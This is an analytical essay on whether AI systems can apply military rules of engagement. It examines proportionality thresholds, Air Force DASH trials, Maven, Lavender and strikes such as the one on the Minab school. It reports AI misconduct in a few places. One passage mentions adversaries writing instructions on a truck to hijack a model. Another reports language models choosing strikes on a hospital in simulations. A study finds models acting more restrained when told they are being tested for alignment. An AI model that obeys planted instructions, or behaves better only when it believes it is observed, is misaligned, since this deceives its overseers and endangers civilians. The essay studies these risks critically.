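Another approach is to let a language model read the rules as officers write them. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes older rule-based software, which always gives the same output for the same input, from systems that learn patterns from data. A language model is the newer kind. It could apply "adopting an attack profile", one of the handbook's signs of hostile intent, to a situation that no programmer had listed. It would also have a good chance of noticing that the sample reply from headquarters named two different rules.

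But understanding the words would not reveal what the driver intends. A model's answer may also change with the wording of the question, and models given the same simulated crises have chosen very different numbers of civilian targets. An enemy could also write instructions on the side of a truck to try to control the model.

Such a model is probably safest in planning. It could translate the rules into logical conditions and invent awkward cases, such as the braking truck, for officers to check before the mission. During the mission, it could be allowed to block an attack but not to authorise one. Its mistakes would then cause missed targets, which can also lead to deaths, but not wrongful engagements that the other checks would have prevented.

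### Whether software can compute proportionality

The handbook's model checklist for planned attacks has ten questions. Software could answer some of them, such as whether the target is on a no-strike list, by looking them up. The tenth is whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can't look that up, because there is no common unit for measuring civilian deaths against the destruction of a rocket launcher.

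Software can still do part of the work. Suppose a commander has three ways to attack a launcher beside a market:

| Option | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb now | 90% | 4 |
| Missile now | 90% | 1 |
| Missile after the market closes | 70% | 0.1 |

The bomb is clearly the worst choice now, because the missile has the same chance of success and would kill fewer people. A program can rule it out without comparing lives with launchers. Attacking now with the missile, instead of waiting, adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success and 0.9 expected deaths, or 4.5 deaths for each additional launcher destroyed (0.9 ÷ 0.2). The program can calculate this figure, but a person has to judge whether it is too high.

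Arkin's team put that judgement in a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian harm, from none to high. At the lowest level of importance, the drone could attack only if its estimate of civilian harm was none, and at the highest it could attack even if the estimate was high. The values were hypothetical, but any such table leaves most of the decision to whoever fills it in and assigns each target its level. For example, an officer who gives a target the top level removes the table's limit on civilian harm.

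Armed forces have also used a simpler number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the expected civilian casualties from a strike exceed it, an officer must get approval from someone more senior. US forces reportedly used a value of 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Pentagon had dropped such values from its doctrine by 2018.

Supporters of numerical thresholds can argue that commanders already weigh lives against military gains and that a number makes the comparison explicit. Senior officers can set the number calmly, before anyone is under fire. It makes similar units treat similar cases alike, and investigators can later check whether they did. The handbook itself allows commanders to forbid attacks expected to kill more than a specified number of civilians, as a restriction beyond what the law requires.

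A single cut-off for expected deaths ignores the military advantage of an attack. With a cut-off of ten, an attack expected to kill eight people to destroy one parked supply truck would need no senior approval, although the harm would plainly be excessive. Approval would be required for an attack expected to kill twelve people, even if it would stop a missile from hitting a full hospital. The cut-off also leaves out injuries, lost homes and damage to the water supply. And because it applies to each attack separately, twenty attacks expected to kill four people each would need no senior approval, although together they would be expected to kill 80.

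Averages can also obscure risk. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 10 per cent chance of killing 20 people has the same expected number of deaths as an attack that is certain to kill two. A commander might reasonably want to treat the two attacks differently.

People also tend to judge later evidence against the first number they see, so officers may come to treat the cut-off as an acceptable number of deaths. Even then, an officer whose estimate falls below the cut-off still has a legal duty to decide whether the harm would be excessive. A machine that used the same cut-off as its only test would attack whenever the estimate was low enough. That would turn a rule about who decides into a rule about whether to attack, which is a strong reason not to copy existing cut-offs into autonomous weapons.

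A threshold of zero, under which a machine may attack only if it estimates no civilian harm, avoids the hardest part of the problem because nobody has to specify how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a launcher. The estimate can still be wrong, and the machine would have to forgo many lawful attacks or refer them to a person. Those drawbacks seem acceptable in most settings, but not where people are about to die because the machine did not fire.

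### Changing a machine's rules during an operation

Under the handbook, commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not exceed them. Machines could work the same way. The sergeant beside the gun could immediately forbid it to fire, while only the authority that issued the rules could give it new permissions. Arkin's team would also require two people to approve any change to the stored version of the law.

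Overrides complicate this. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a program that advises people about their responsibility before a mission, and discusses what could follow if operators can override the robot's restrictions. In the later design, an operator may be able to restore weapons that the guilt score has disabled, but must explicitly accept responsibility and face an outside review. But an operator who overrode a prohibition would be exceeding the rules, which even a commander may not do under the handbook.

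New rules also have to reach the machine. If headquarters announces a ceasefire while five of its 100 guns are out of contact, those five will go on applying the old rules. Headquarters could make every permission expire after a few hours unless someone renewed it. The enemy could then stop the guns from firing by jamming the radio for long enough, but for a gun that attacks people, this is usually better than fighting on after a ceasefire.

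### Allies with different rules

Allies often fight under different rules. Cole and colleagues give a sample table for four countries enforcing sanctions at sea, part of which appears here:

| Action | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend other countries' units | Yes | Yes | Yes | With permission |
| Fire warning shots | With permission | Yes | No | Yes |
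| Fire to disable a ship | With permission | No | No | Yes |
| Board a ship that does not comply | No | No | No | Yes |

If the four countries shared a system that did only what all of them allowed, it could defend their units once country D had given permission, but it could take none of the other actions. Cole and colleagues advise countries to negotiate instead of accepting this minimum. The countries may also mean different things by the same words, since some use "hostile intent" to decide when they may act in self-defence and others to decide when they may use force to accomplish the mission.

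A shared system could instead store each country's rules separately and apply those of whichever country commands the weapon. This would work for a gun that country A owns and operates alone. It becomes harder if country D's radar finds the target, country B's software identifies it and country A's gun fires.

One of the handbook's sample rules forbids a force from identifying targets using information from a named source. If country A applied this rule to country B's data, country A's gun could not use a track that combined readings from both countries. The software would have to record where each reading came from and recalculate the track without country B's. If that left too little evidence to identify the target, country A's gun would have to hold fire, even while an ally's gun with the same combined track was allowed to shoot.

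## What tests of machines against people have found

The US Air Force has run the most direct public comparisons of officers and software, in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft from consoles and assign them to targets. In each trial, companies and a team of Air Force programmers build tools for part of that work, usually in about two weeks.

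The first trial, in April 2025, involved rules of engagement. The tools had to recommend which actions against something on the map were "possible, permissible, and desirable". Crews first worked without the software, as a human baseline, and then used it on similar problems. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the official account, reports that crews with the tools decided seven times faster on average, and that the software's error rate was about the same as people's. Some of the extra speed may have come from practice, since the crews always used the tools second.

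The account gives no separate error rate for breaches of the rules of engagement. A tool that often broke those rules but never overlooked an available aircraft could have scored the same as a crew that always followed them but often overlooked aircraft.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

In DASH 2, in July 2025, crews and software were given an already identified target and chose the best weapon system to destroy it. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the machines were 16 times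 faster. They may have been measuring different things, but the tools were much faster by either figure.

The quality of the plans is harder to judge. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". The general said some of the AI's plans would not fully work, and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both statements can be true, because people also produce bad plans. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, but that is only a prediction.

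Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need about 50 minutes per problem. The tools ranked their options, so an officer would probably look only at the first few. The most useful figure would therefore be how often the top-ranked option was valid, but the published results don't include it.

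### 97 per cent against 48 per cent

In DASH 3, in September 2025, the task was to produce fuller plans that accounted for fuel, timing, routes, risk and supporting aircraft. American, British and Canadian personnel took around 19 minutes, and the Air Force judged 48 per cent of their plans "viable and tactically valid". The best tool scored 97 per cent, and the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

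This is the strongest published result in favour of machines, and it still holds when their greater output is taken into account. A crew that took 19 minutes per plan would produce about three plans an hour, one or two of them unworkable. A tool that produced one plan a minute and was right 97 per cent of the time would also produce about two unworkable plans an hour, but out of 60. If it were right 70 per cent of the time, as the DASH 2 tool was, 18 of the 60 would be unworkable.

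However, the 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is for people in general. Choosing the best tool after the test inflates its score. If seven tools each had an 80 per cent chance of getting any plan right, and each produced 20 plans, luck alone would raise the best score to about 91 per cent on average. That effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 points, but the gap between a typical tool and a typical crew was probably smaller.

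The conditions also favoured the software. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Everyone, including the companies, received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The winning company had reworked the spreadsheets and text so its software could use them. A fairer comparison would give the crew an equally well-prepared, searchable briefing, and specialists in the unfamiliar weapons if a real headquarters would have them.

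In DASH 2, the tools made mistakes by choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making these mistakes.

The Air Force, which hopes to buy such tools, designed the scenario, scored the plans and published the results. Outsiders can't check how strictly it defined "viable". The term also doesn't cover whether the target was lawful, so a plan to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade could have been viable and tactically valid.

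### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a trial called MASH, in which software tools from different companies passed work to one another to recommend an action against a target, match a weapon to it and plan the support. One captain said a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that they could now finish five or six in that time (Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). His team had also had a week's practice by then. Ohlund said early trends showed faster decisions but analysis was continuing, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

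Speed is a poor guide to how well linked tools work, because early mistakes carry forward, as they do in the judgements about the truck. If errors are independent, a chain of three tools that are each right 97 per cent of the time would be right about 91 per cent of the time. If each tool is right 70 per cent of the time, the chain would be right only about 34 per cent of the time.

In another DASH trial, held in July 2026, the organisers compared runs with and without the tools and changed the rules of engagement partway through the scenario. Data on how often people and software broke the new rules would help show whether a machine can follow changing orders. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes the design but gives no accuracy figures.

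### Recognising targets in images

In a comparison that became public in 2024, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects about 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the corps tried the software. Maven picked out a disused tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the parts of the system could work together, but one target is not enough to estimate an error rate.

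The two percentages don't show how often the people and the machine each marked a civilian object as military, which matters most for wrongful engagements. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven includes many AI projects besides the Smart System platform. The 60 per cent figure therefore does not measure the platform that US forces used against Iran. The percentages are also old, and image recognition has since improved. The best models in the HumanVQA experiment beat people even when the people had unlimited time, so a repeat of the Army's test might come out differently.

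An army might still have used the software, despite its lower score, because it could examine more images. Suppose an area contains 1,000 tanks and the analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the images, which show 100 of the tanks. At 84 per cent, they would find 84. Software that examined every image at 60 per cent would find 600, though it might also mistake far more tractors for tanks.

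### Language models choosing targets

In Drinkall's simulations, language models chose from a menu that named each target, so they did not have to recognize targets themselves. One model played six invented countries in a crisis over the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each country took up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 options ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes, and five were strikes on plainly civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

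Drinkall separately counted strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall also recorded the average and the highest expected civilian deaths, using figures based on real attacks that ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
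|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The breach rates in the first column are higher than the rate per decision. Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were less than 2 per cent of the possible total. But the strikes were clustered, and simulations that included any had about five on average, whichever model was playing (the second column divided by the first). The models differed mainly in how often their simulations included civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those simulations had.

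Half of the available options were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. Strikes on dual-use targets can also be lawful, depending on how the enemy uses the target and how many civilians are at risk. But choosing to bomb a labelled hospital is a failure, even without officers' results for comparison.

### Newer models and the judgement of legal experts

*WARBENCH* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, is the closest thing to a repeat on 2026 models. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a plan of action. Experts in military law had turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models, all among the nine being tested, used these to mark the plans.

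Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0 per cent of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent. Compressing them to run faster lowered their scores, in one case from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Weapons that must work without a radio link need a model small enough to fit on board, and a large model's good score in a data centre is weak evidence of how a smaller one on a drone would perform.

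Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, more than any other kind. It is also the kind lawyers are most likely to disagree about, so these scores depend heavily on how the experts wrote their checklists.

Li and colleagues also tested the models with poor information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with conflicting reports. The models tended to choose one version of events and act on it instead of becoming more cautious. Officers might do the same, but the study did not test any.

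One part of the study used human experts' verdicts to check the automated markers. On 27 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts in 25 when it used their checklist and in 21 when it did not. The published percentages imply that the experts considered 13 of the plans lawful and 14 unlawful. Without the checklist, the model judged 2 of the lawful plans unlawful and missed 4 of the unlawful ones. With it, the model made no errors on the lawful plans and missed 2 of the unlawful ones.

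This is the closest published comparison of a machine's legal judgement with people's, but it could not have shown the machine to be better, because any disagreement with the experts counted as the machine's mistake. In a fairer test, serving commanders and legal advisers would judge the same cases as the machine under the same time limit, and a separate panel would decide which answers were right. The sample is also small, and stronger models have appeared since.

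A model may also behave better in such tests than in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin asked 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.72. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average to 7.29, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success was the largest influence on 17 of the models without the added sentence, but civilian casualties became the largest influence on 12 when it was included.

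A model that recognised a targeting test as a test might show more restraint than it would in war, although few tests are so obvious, and attacking a truck is a different decision from starting a war. Chupilkin recommends running evaluations both with and without an obvious sign that they are evaluations. Soldiers also behave better when they know someone is watching, so a fair trial would have to control for this in both models and soldiers.

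### DARPA's comparison with trusted people

Some decisions have no agreed right answer to score a person or machine against. Two experienced commanders may choose differently in the same situation, as DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, noted when it announced a programme called In the Moment. The programme aims to measure how closely a machine's choices match those of people whom others trust. It has covered medical triage (deciding whom to treat first) and, since April 2025, cyber defence, but not targeting.

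*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, explains the method. Researchers first measure a person's priorities, such as how strongly a medic favours casualties from their own unit. A language model then rates each choice on the same scale, and a program selects the one closest to the person's score. If the medic scores 0.2 and the choices score 0.1 and 0.8, the program picks the one that scores 0.1.

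In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested the approach with 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. When they had to choose between a system matched to their priorities and an unmatched one, the participants delegated to the matched system 85 per cent of the time. They also trusted a system more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so similarity accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

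This method would have a serious drawback for targeting, because a commander who accepts too many civilian deaths would get software that allows just as many, and might trust it more for that reason. Matching a person's priorities could make a machine's behaviour more predictable to that person, but someone would still have to decide whose priorities it should copy.

A second DARPA programme, ASIMOV, is trying to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for the work. A reliable scale of difficulty would help compare people with machines, because a machine that does well on easy cases may do badly on hard ones.

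### What nobody has compared in public

The published tests cover the judgements about the truck very unevenly.

| Judgement | Public comparison of people and machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting an object and identifying its type | The Army's figures of 84 and 60 per cent, without a rate of false marks |
| Whose it is | None found |
| Whether anyone may attack it | DASH 1 included rules of engagement but gave no separate score for them; Li and colleagues used experts only as the standard |
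| Whether the civilian harm would be excessive | None found with officers and machines judging the same attacks |
| Which weapon to use and how to plan the attack | DASH 2, DASH 3 and MASH |
| Whether to fire or hold fire at the last moment | None found |

Software's advantage is clearest in planning, where the crew already knows what the target is and an evaluator can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel. Kendall's condition for letting a machine decide whom to kill also depends on the other judgements. Of these, the decision to hold fire is the hardest to test in trials like DASH, which score crews and software on producing more valid plans in less time. If a battle manager had stopped to ask whether there were children in the tanks, as there were in Somalia, that crew would have finished fewer plans.

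## How people and machines have performed together

Armed forces that use AI for targeting usually require a person to approve the software's recommendations. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). This rule protects civilians only if the person rejects some of the software's wrong recommendations. Its drawback is that the person will also reject some of the right ones.

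### Two ways to misuse advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which psychologists call errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, the sergeant at the checkpoint might fire on a farmer's truck because the screen labels it "possible explosives", although she can see onions under the tarpaulin. In an error of omission, she might wave a bomber through because the screen shows no label, although the truck sits oddly low on its springs.

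In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the people using it noticed the event about 59 per cent of the time, while people working without it noticed the same events about 97 per cent of the time. People with the aid also usually followed its advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments that they knew were accurate contradicted it.

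People can also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. An officer who has seen targeting software mistake a tractor for a tank may then reject its advice even when it is right.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested whether people trust AI advice too much or too little in a national-security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most.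 A short course on AI could therefore make soldiers too trusting if it teaches them what the software can do but not how it fails. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may differ among trained crews.

A better machine can also make its user perform worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications, and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, accepted its choices more readily and were less accurate than recruiters with the weaker AI. They had learned that checking was rarely worth the effort, as an officer does after approving hundreds of sound recommendations in a row.

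### When a team beats both its members

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest study of whether people and AI do better together, pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large improvement, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while people and AI did better together at creating things such as text and images.

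Two of the pooled experiments show what made the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at recognising birds could tell when the AI was wrong, so they used its good answers and discarded the bad ones. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one couldn't judge whether their own answer or the AI's was better, and they overruled the AI too often when it was right. Across the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

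The condition for a useful human check can be written down. Suppose each decision has two possible answers. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the machine is right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person catches, and *r* the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly rejects. The team is then right in this share of cases:

*m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

This is more than *m*, the machine's own score, only if *c*/*r* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). The person has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one if the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99 per cent of the time. The table shows results for one officer who catches half of the machine's mistakes and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of its correct answers.

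| Machine alone | Machine with this officer |
|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 97% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 94.6% |

The same officer who greatly improves a weak machine's results makes a strong machine's results worse. The calculation overstates her contribution because it assumes that she stays equally alert as the machine improves, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters became less alert.

But accuracy counts all mistakes as equal, and in targeting a wrongful attack can be much worse than a missed target. Suppose the officer can only block attacks, and a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. If the machine that is right 99 per cent of the time makes 100 recommendations, 99 are lawful targets and one is not. Attacking all of them gives a total of 99 − 19 = 80. The officer blocks about five of the lawful attacks and has an even chance of blocking the wrongful one, so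 the expected total rises to about 84.6. She improves the expected result even though she makes the team less accurate. The argument that people only make a good machine's results worse therefore applies more to tasks like matching weapons to targets than to the decision to kill somebody. The officer's improvement also depends on missed targets doing little harm, which would not be true if one of the five was a truck bomb.

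Few of the pooled experiments resemble war, and they date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they tested older AI. The published results of the Air Force's DASH trials don't give scores for crews alone, tools alone and the two together on the same problems, so they cannot show whether the crews improved on what the tools did alone. The only public evidence on that question comes from wars.

### A vehicle in Barisha

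US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, one night in 2019. Most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, in the Syrian village of Barisha, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home. Software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed the two friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

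*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, bases its account of Maven's part in the attack on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Barakat says the three were farm labourers coming home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked and might otherwise have missed. The commander still had to decide who was inside and whether they threatened the raid, and the detection didn't help him with that. Software that finds more objects gives people more of the kind of decisions they find hardest, even if it never makes a mistake.

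### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on Lavender, the system that scores people in Gaza for signs of membership of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army approved its use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct.

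One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in those roles, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Keating repeats the officers' description of themselves as a "rubber stamp".

Israel's army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the army has not published the sample, the list or the records of who approved what. The officers' accounts agree with each other, but all of them reached the public through one journalist.

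If the figures are right, a 10 per cent error rate over 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. That estimate is rough. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could easily have been between about 7 and 13 per cent, and it would have changed whenever commanders lowered the score needed to mark somebody. The army also did not attack everyone on the list.

The 20-second check could remove only women who had been marked by mistake. According to the officers, the system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. Nearly all the men among them would have passed the check. If 100 names in every 1,000 were wrong and 20 of those belonged to women, the check would remove the 20 and leave 80 mistakes among 980 names, so the error rate would fall only from 10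 per cent to about 8.

Proper checks would have taken much longer, but they were possible. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each, which 40 officers working ten hours a day could finish in a month. If the officers' account is accurate, the checks were short because of what commanders wanted from them. The same officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for the killing of one junior militant, so even a correct identification could lead to many civilian deaths.

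### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war with Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 182, and nobody has published a final count. Most of the dead were children. Officials told The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, though Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

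The building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite images that The Washington Post examined with outside experts show a wall around the school from 2015, its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The US target database still listed the site as military. Several people could have corrected this before the missile was launched:

- An analyst doubted the entry as early as 2019, according to a letter to Hegseth from the US senator Tim Kaine, but officials kept revalidating the school as a target (Kaine (2026)). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note went astray because the systems that held the information were not connected.
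- Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said they did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.
- Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours, former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Unless they compared new images with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the entry.

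The claim that the data was old is well supported, because it comes from several groups of officials and the satellite images are consistent with it. The claim that warnings were bypassed comes from anonymous sources. The role of AI is least certain. The Maven Smart System, with help from Anthropic's Claude, suggested targets for the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. But a former senior defence official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The investigators examined whether AI was to blame, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. Nobody has published evidence that software classified the school as a military building.

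Albergotti's sources go further and say that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel, and an internet search would have turned up the school. This is plausible if the software was set up to look for changes, but it is unclear whether it was. A system set up to rank the entries in the database would have ranked this one with the rest. If Maven handled the target that way, it would have helped people act faster on an old human error.

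UN-appointed experts concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime (AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The White House rejected the findings. Even if the building was the intended point of impact, those who chose it could have been mistaken about what it was. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the experts' legal objection was that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

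After the strike on a school in Iran, the US military and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether civilians use a building. Central Command also added more public information, of the kind that might have revealed the school, and tightened its review of planned targets. Maven still can't correct entries in the military's official databases.

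These changes address the missing comparison between old and new evidence. They do less to stop commanders from ignoring warnings, since the databases already contained warnings in February. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets are flagged for old data, and three of the 300 have become civilian sites. A commander who checks will find that the flag was a false alarm 99 times out of 100, and may well stop checking. But if one analyst can re-examine a site in an hour, 30 analysts could check all 300 in a ten-hour shift. The United States chose when to start this war, so it could have made these checks beforehand.

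### The report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, US forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated in the US military that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that the report was false. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026).

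In the incident described in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the error, and one source believed that the incident had "almost started a war". The account depends on four anonymous sources. It leaves out how the analyst used the chatbot and how the error was found, so readers can't tell what went wrong or what went right.

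Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The label fits if the chatbot misidentified the cargo and the analyst accepted its answer. But the analyst may have asked a leading question or given the chatbot a bad translation, in which case the main error was human. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that poor analysts have always hidden the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

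People who later read a fluent report also can't see the machine's part in it. The commanders who planned the boarding had a document from an analyst, and may not have known that it contained a machine's answer they might distrust. Requiring a person to approve every attack doesn't help with this, because people wrote, read and approved this report. Somebody did stop the operation, however, so this is also the only case here in which a check is known to have worked, though it may not have been a human one.

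### Drones over Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians who were running for shelter in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Moffett, drawing on an investigation by The New York Times, writes that AI guided the drones in this attack and that their operators could not control them. Developers had trained the drones to recognise fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near the three civilians.

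Moffett describes this as the first reported case of autonomous weapons being used against civilians. The deaths and the date are the firmest parts of the account. It is harder to establish what the destroyed drone's software was doing, or what its operators had told it to attack before they lost or gave up contact. Moffett adds that the civilians were not the target. On this account, the drone made a flying error where one was likely to kill somebody, rather than mistaking a civilian for a fighter.

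A person watching through the camera might have seen the three running and steered away, though Russian operators with working video links have hit many civilians in this war. The worse decision was probably the earlier one to treat all fuel canisters as targets, which Moffett argues is likely to be a war crime. Whoever made that decision made it for every petrol station the drones might reach. The officer at the checkpoint who switches on the gun at noon has the same problem, but the people who launched these drones sent them towards a city.

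### Kunduz and Kabul

People have made similar mistakes when AI played little or no part. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. US Central Command's investigation, published in 2016, found that the crew had been looking for a different building, which they believed the Taliban held. The coordinates they received led to an open field, so they picked a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list. They passed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters shortly before firing, but nobody there matched them to the list.

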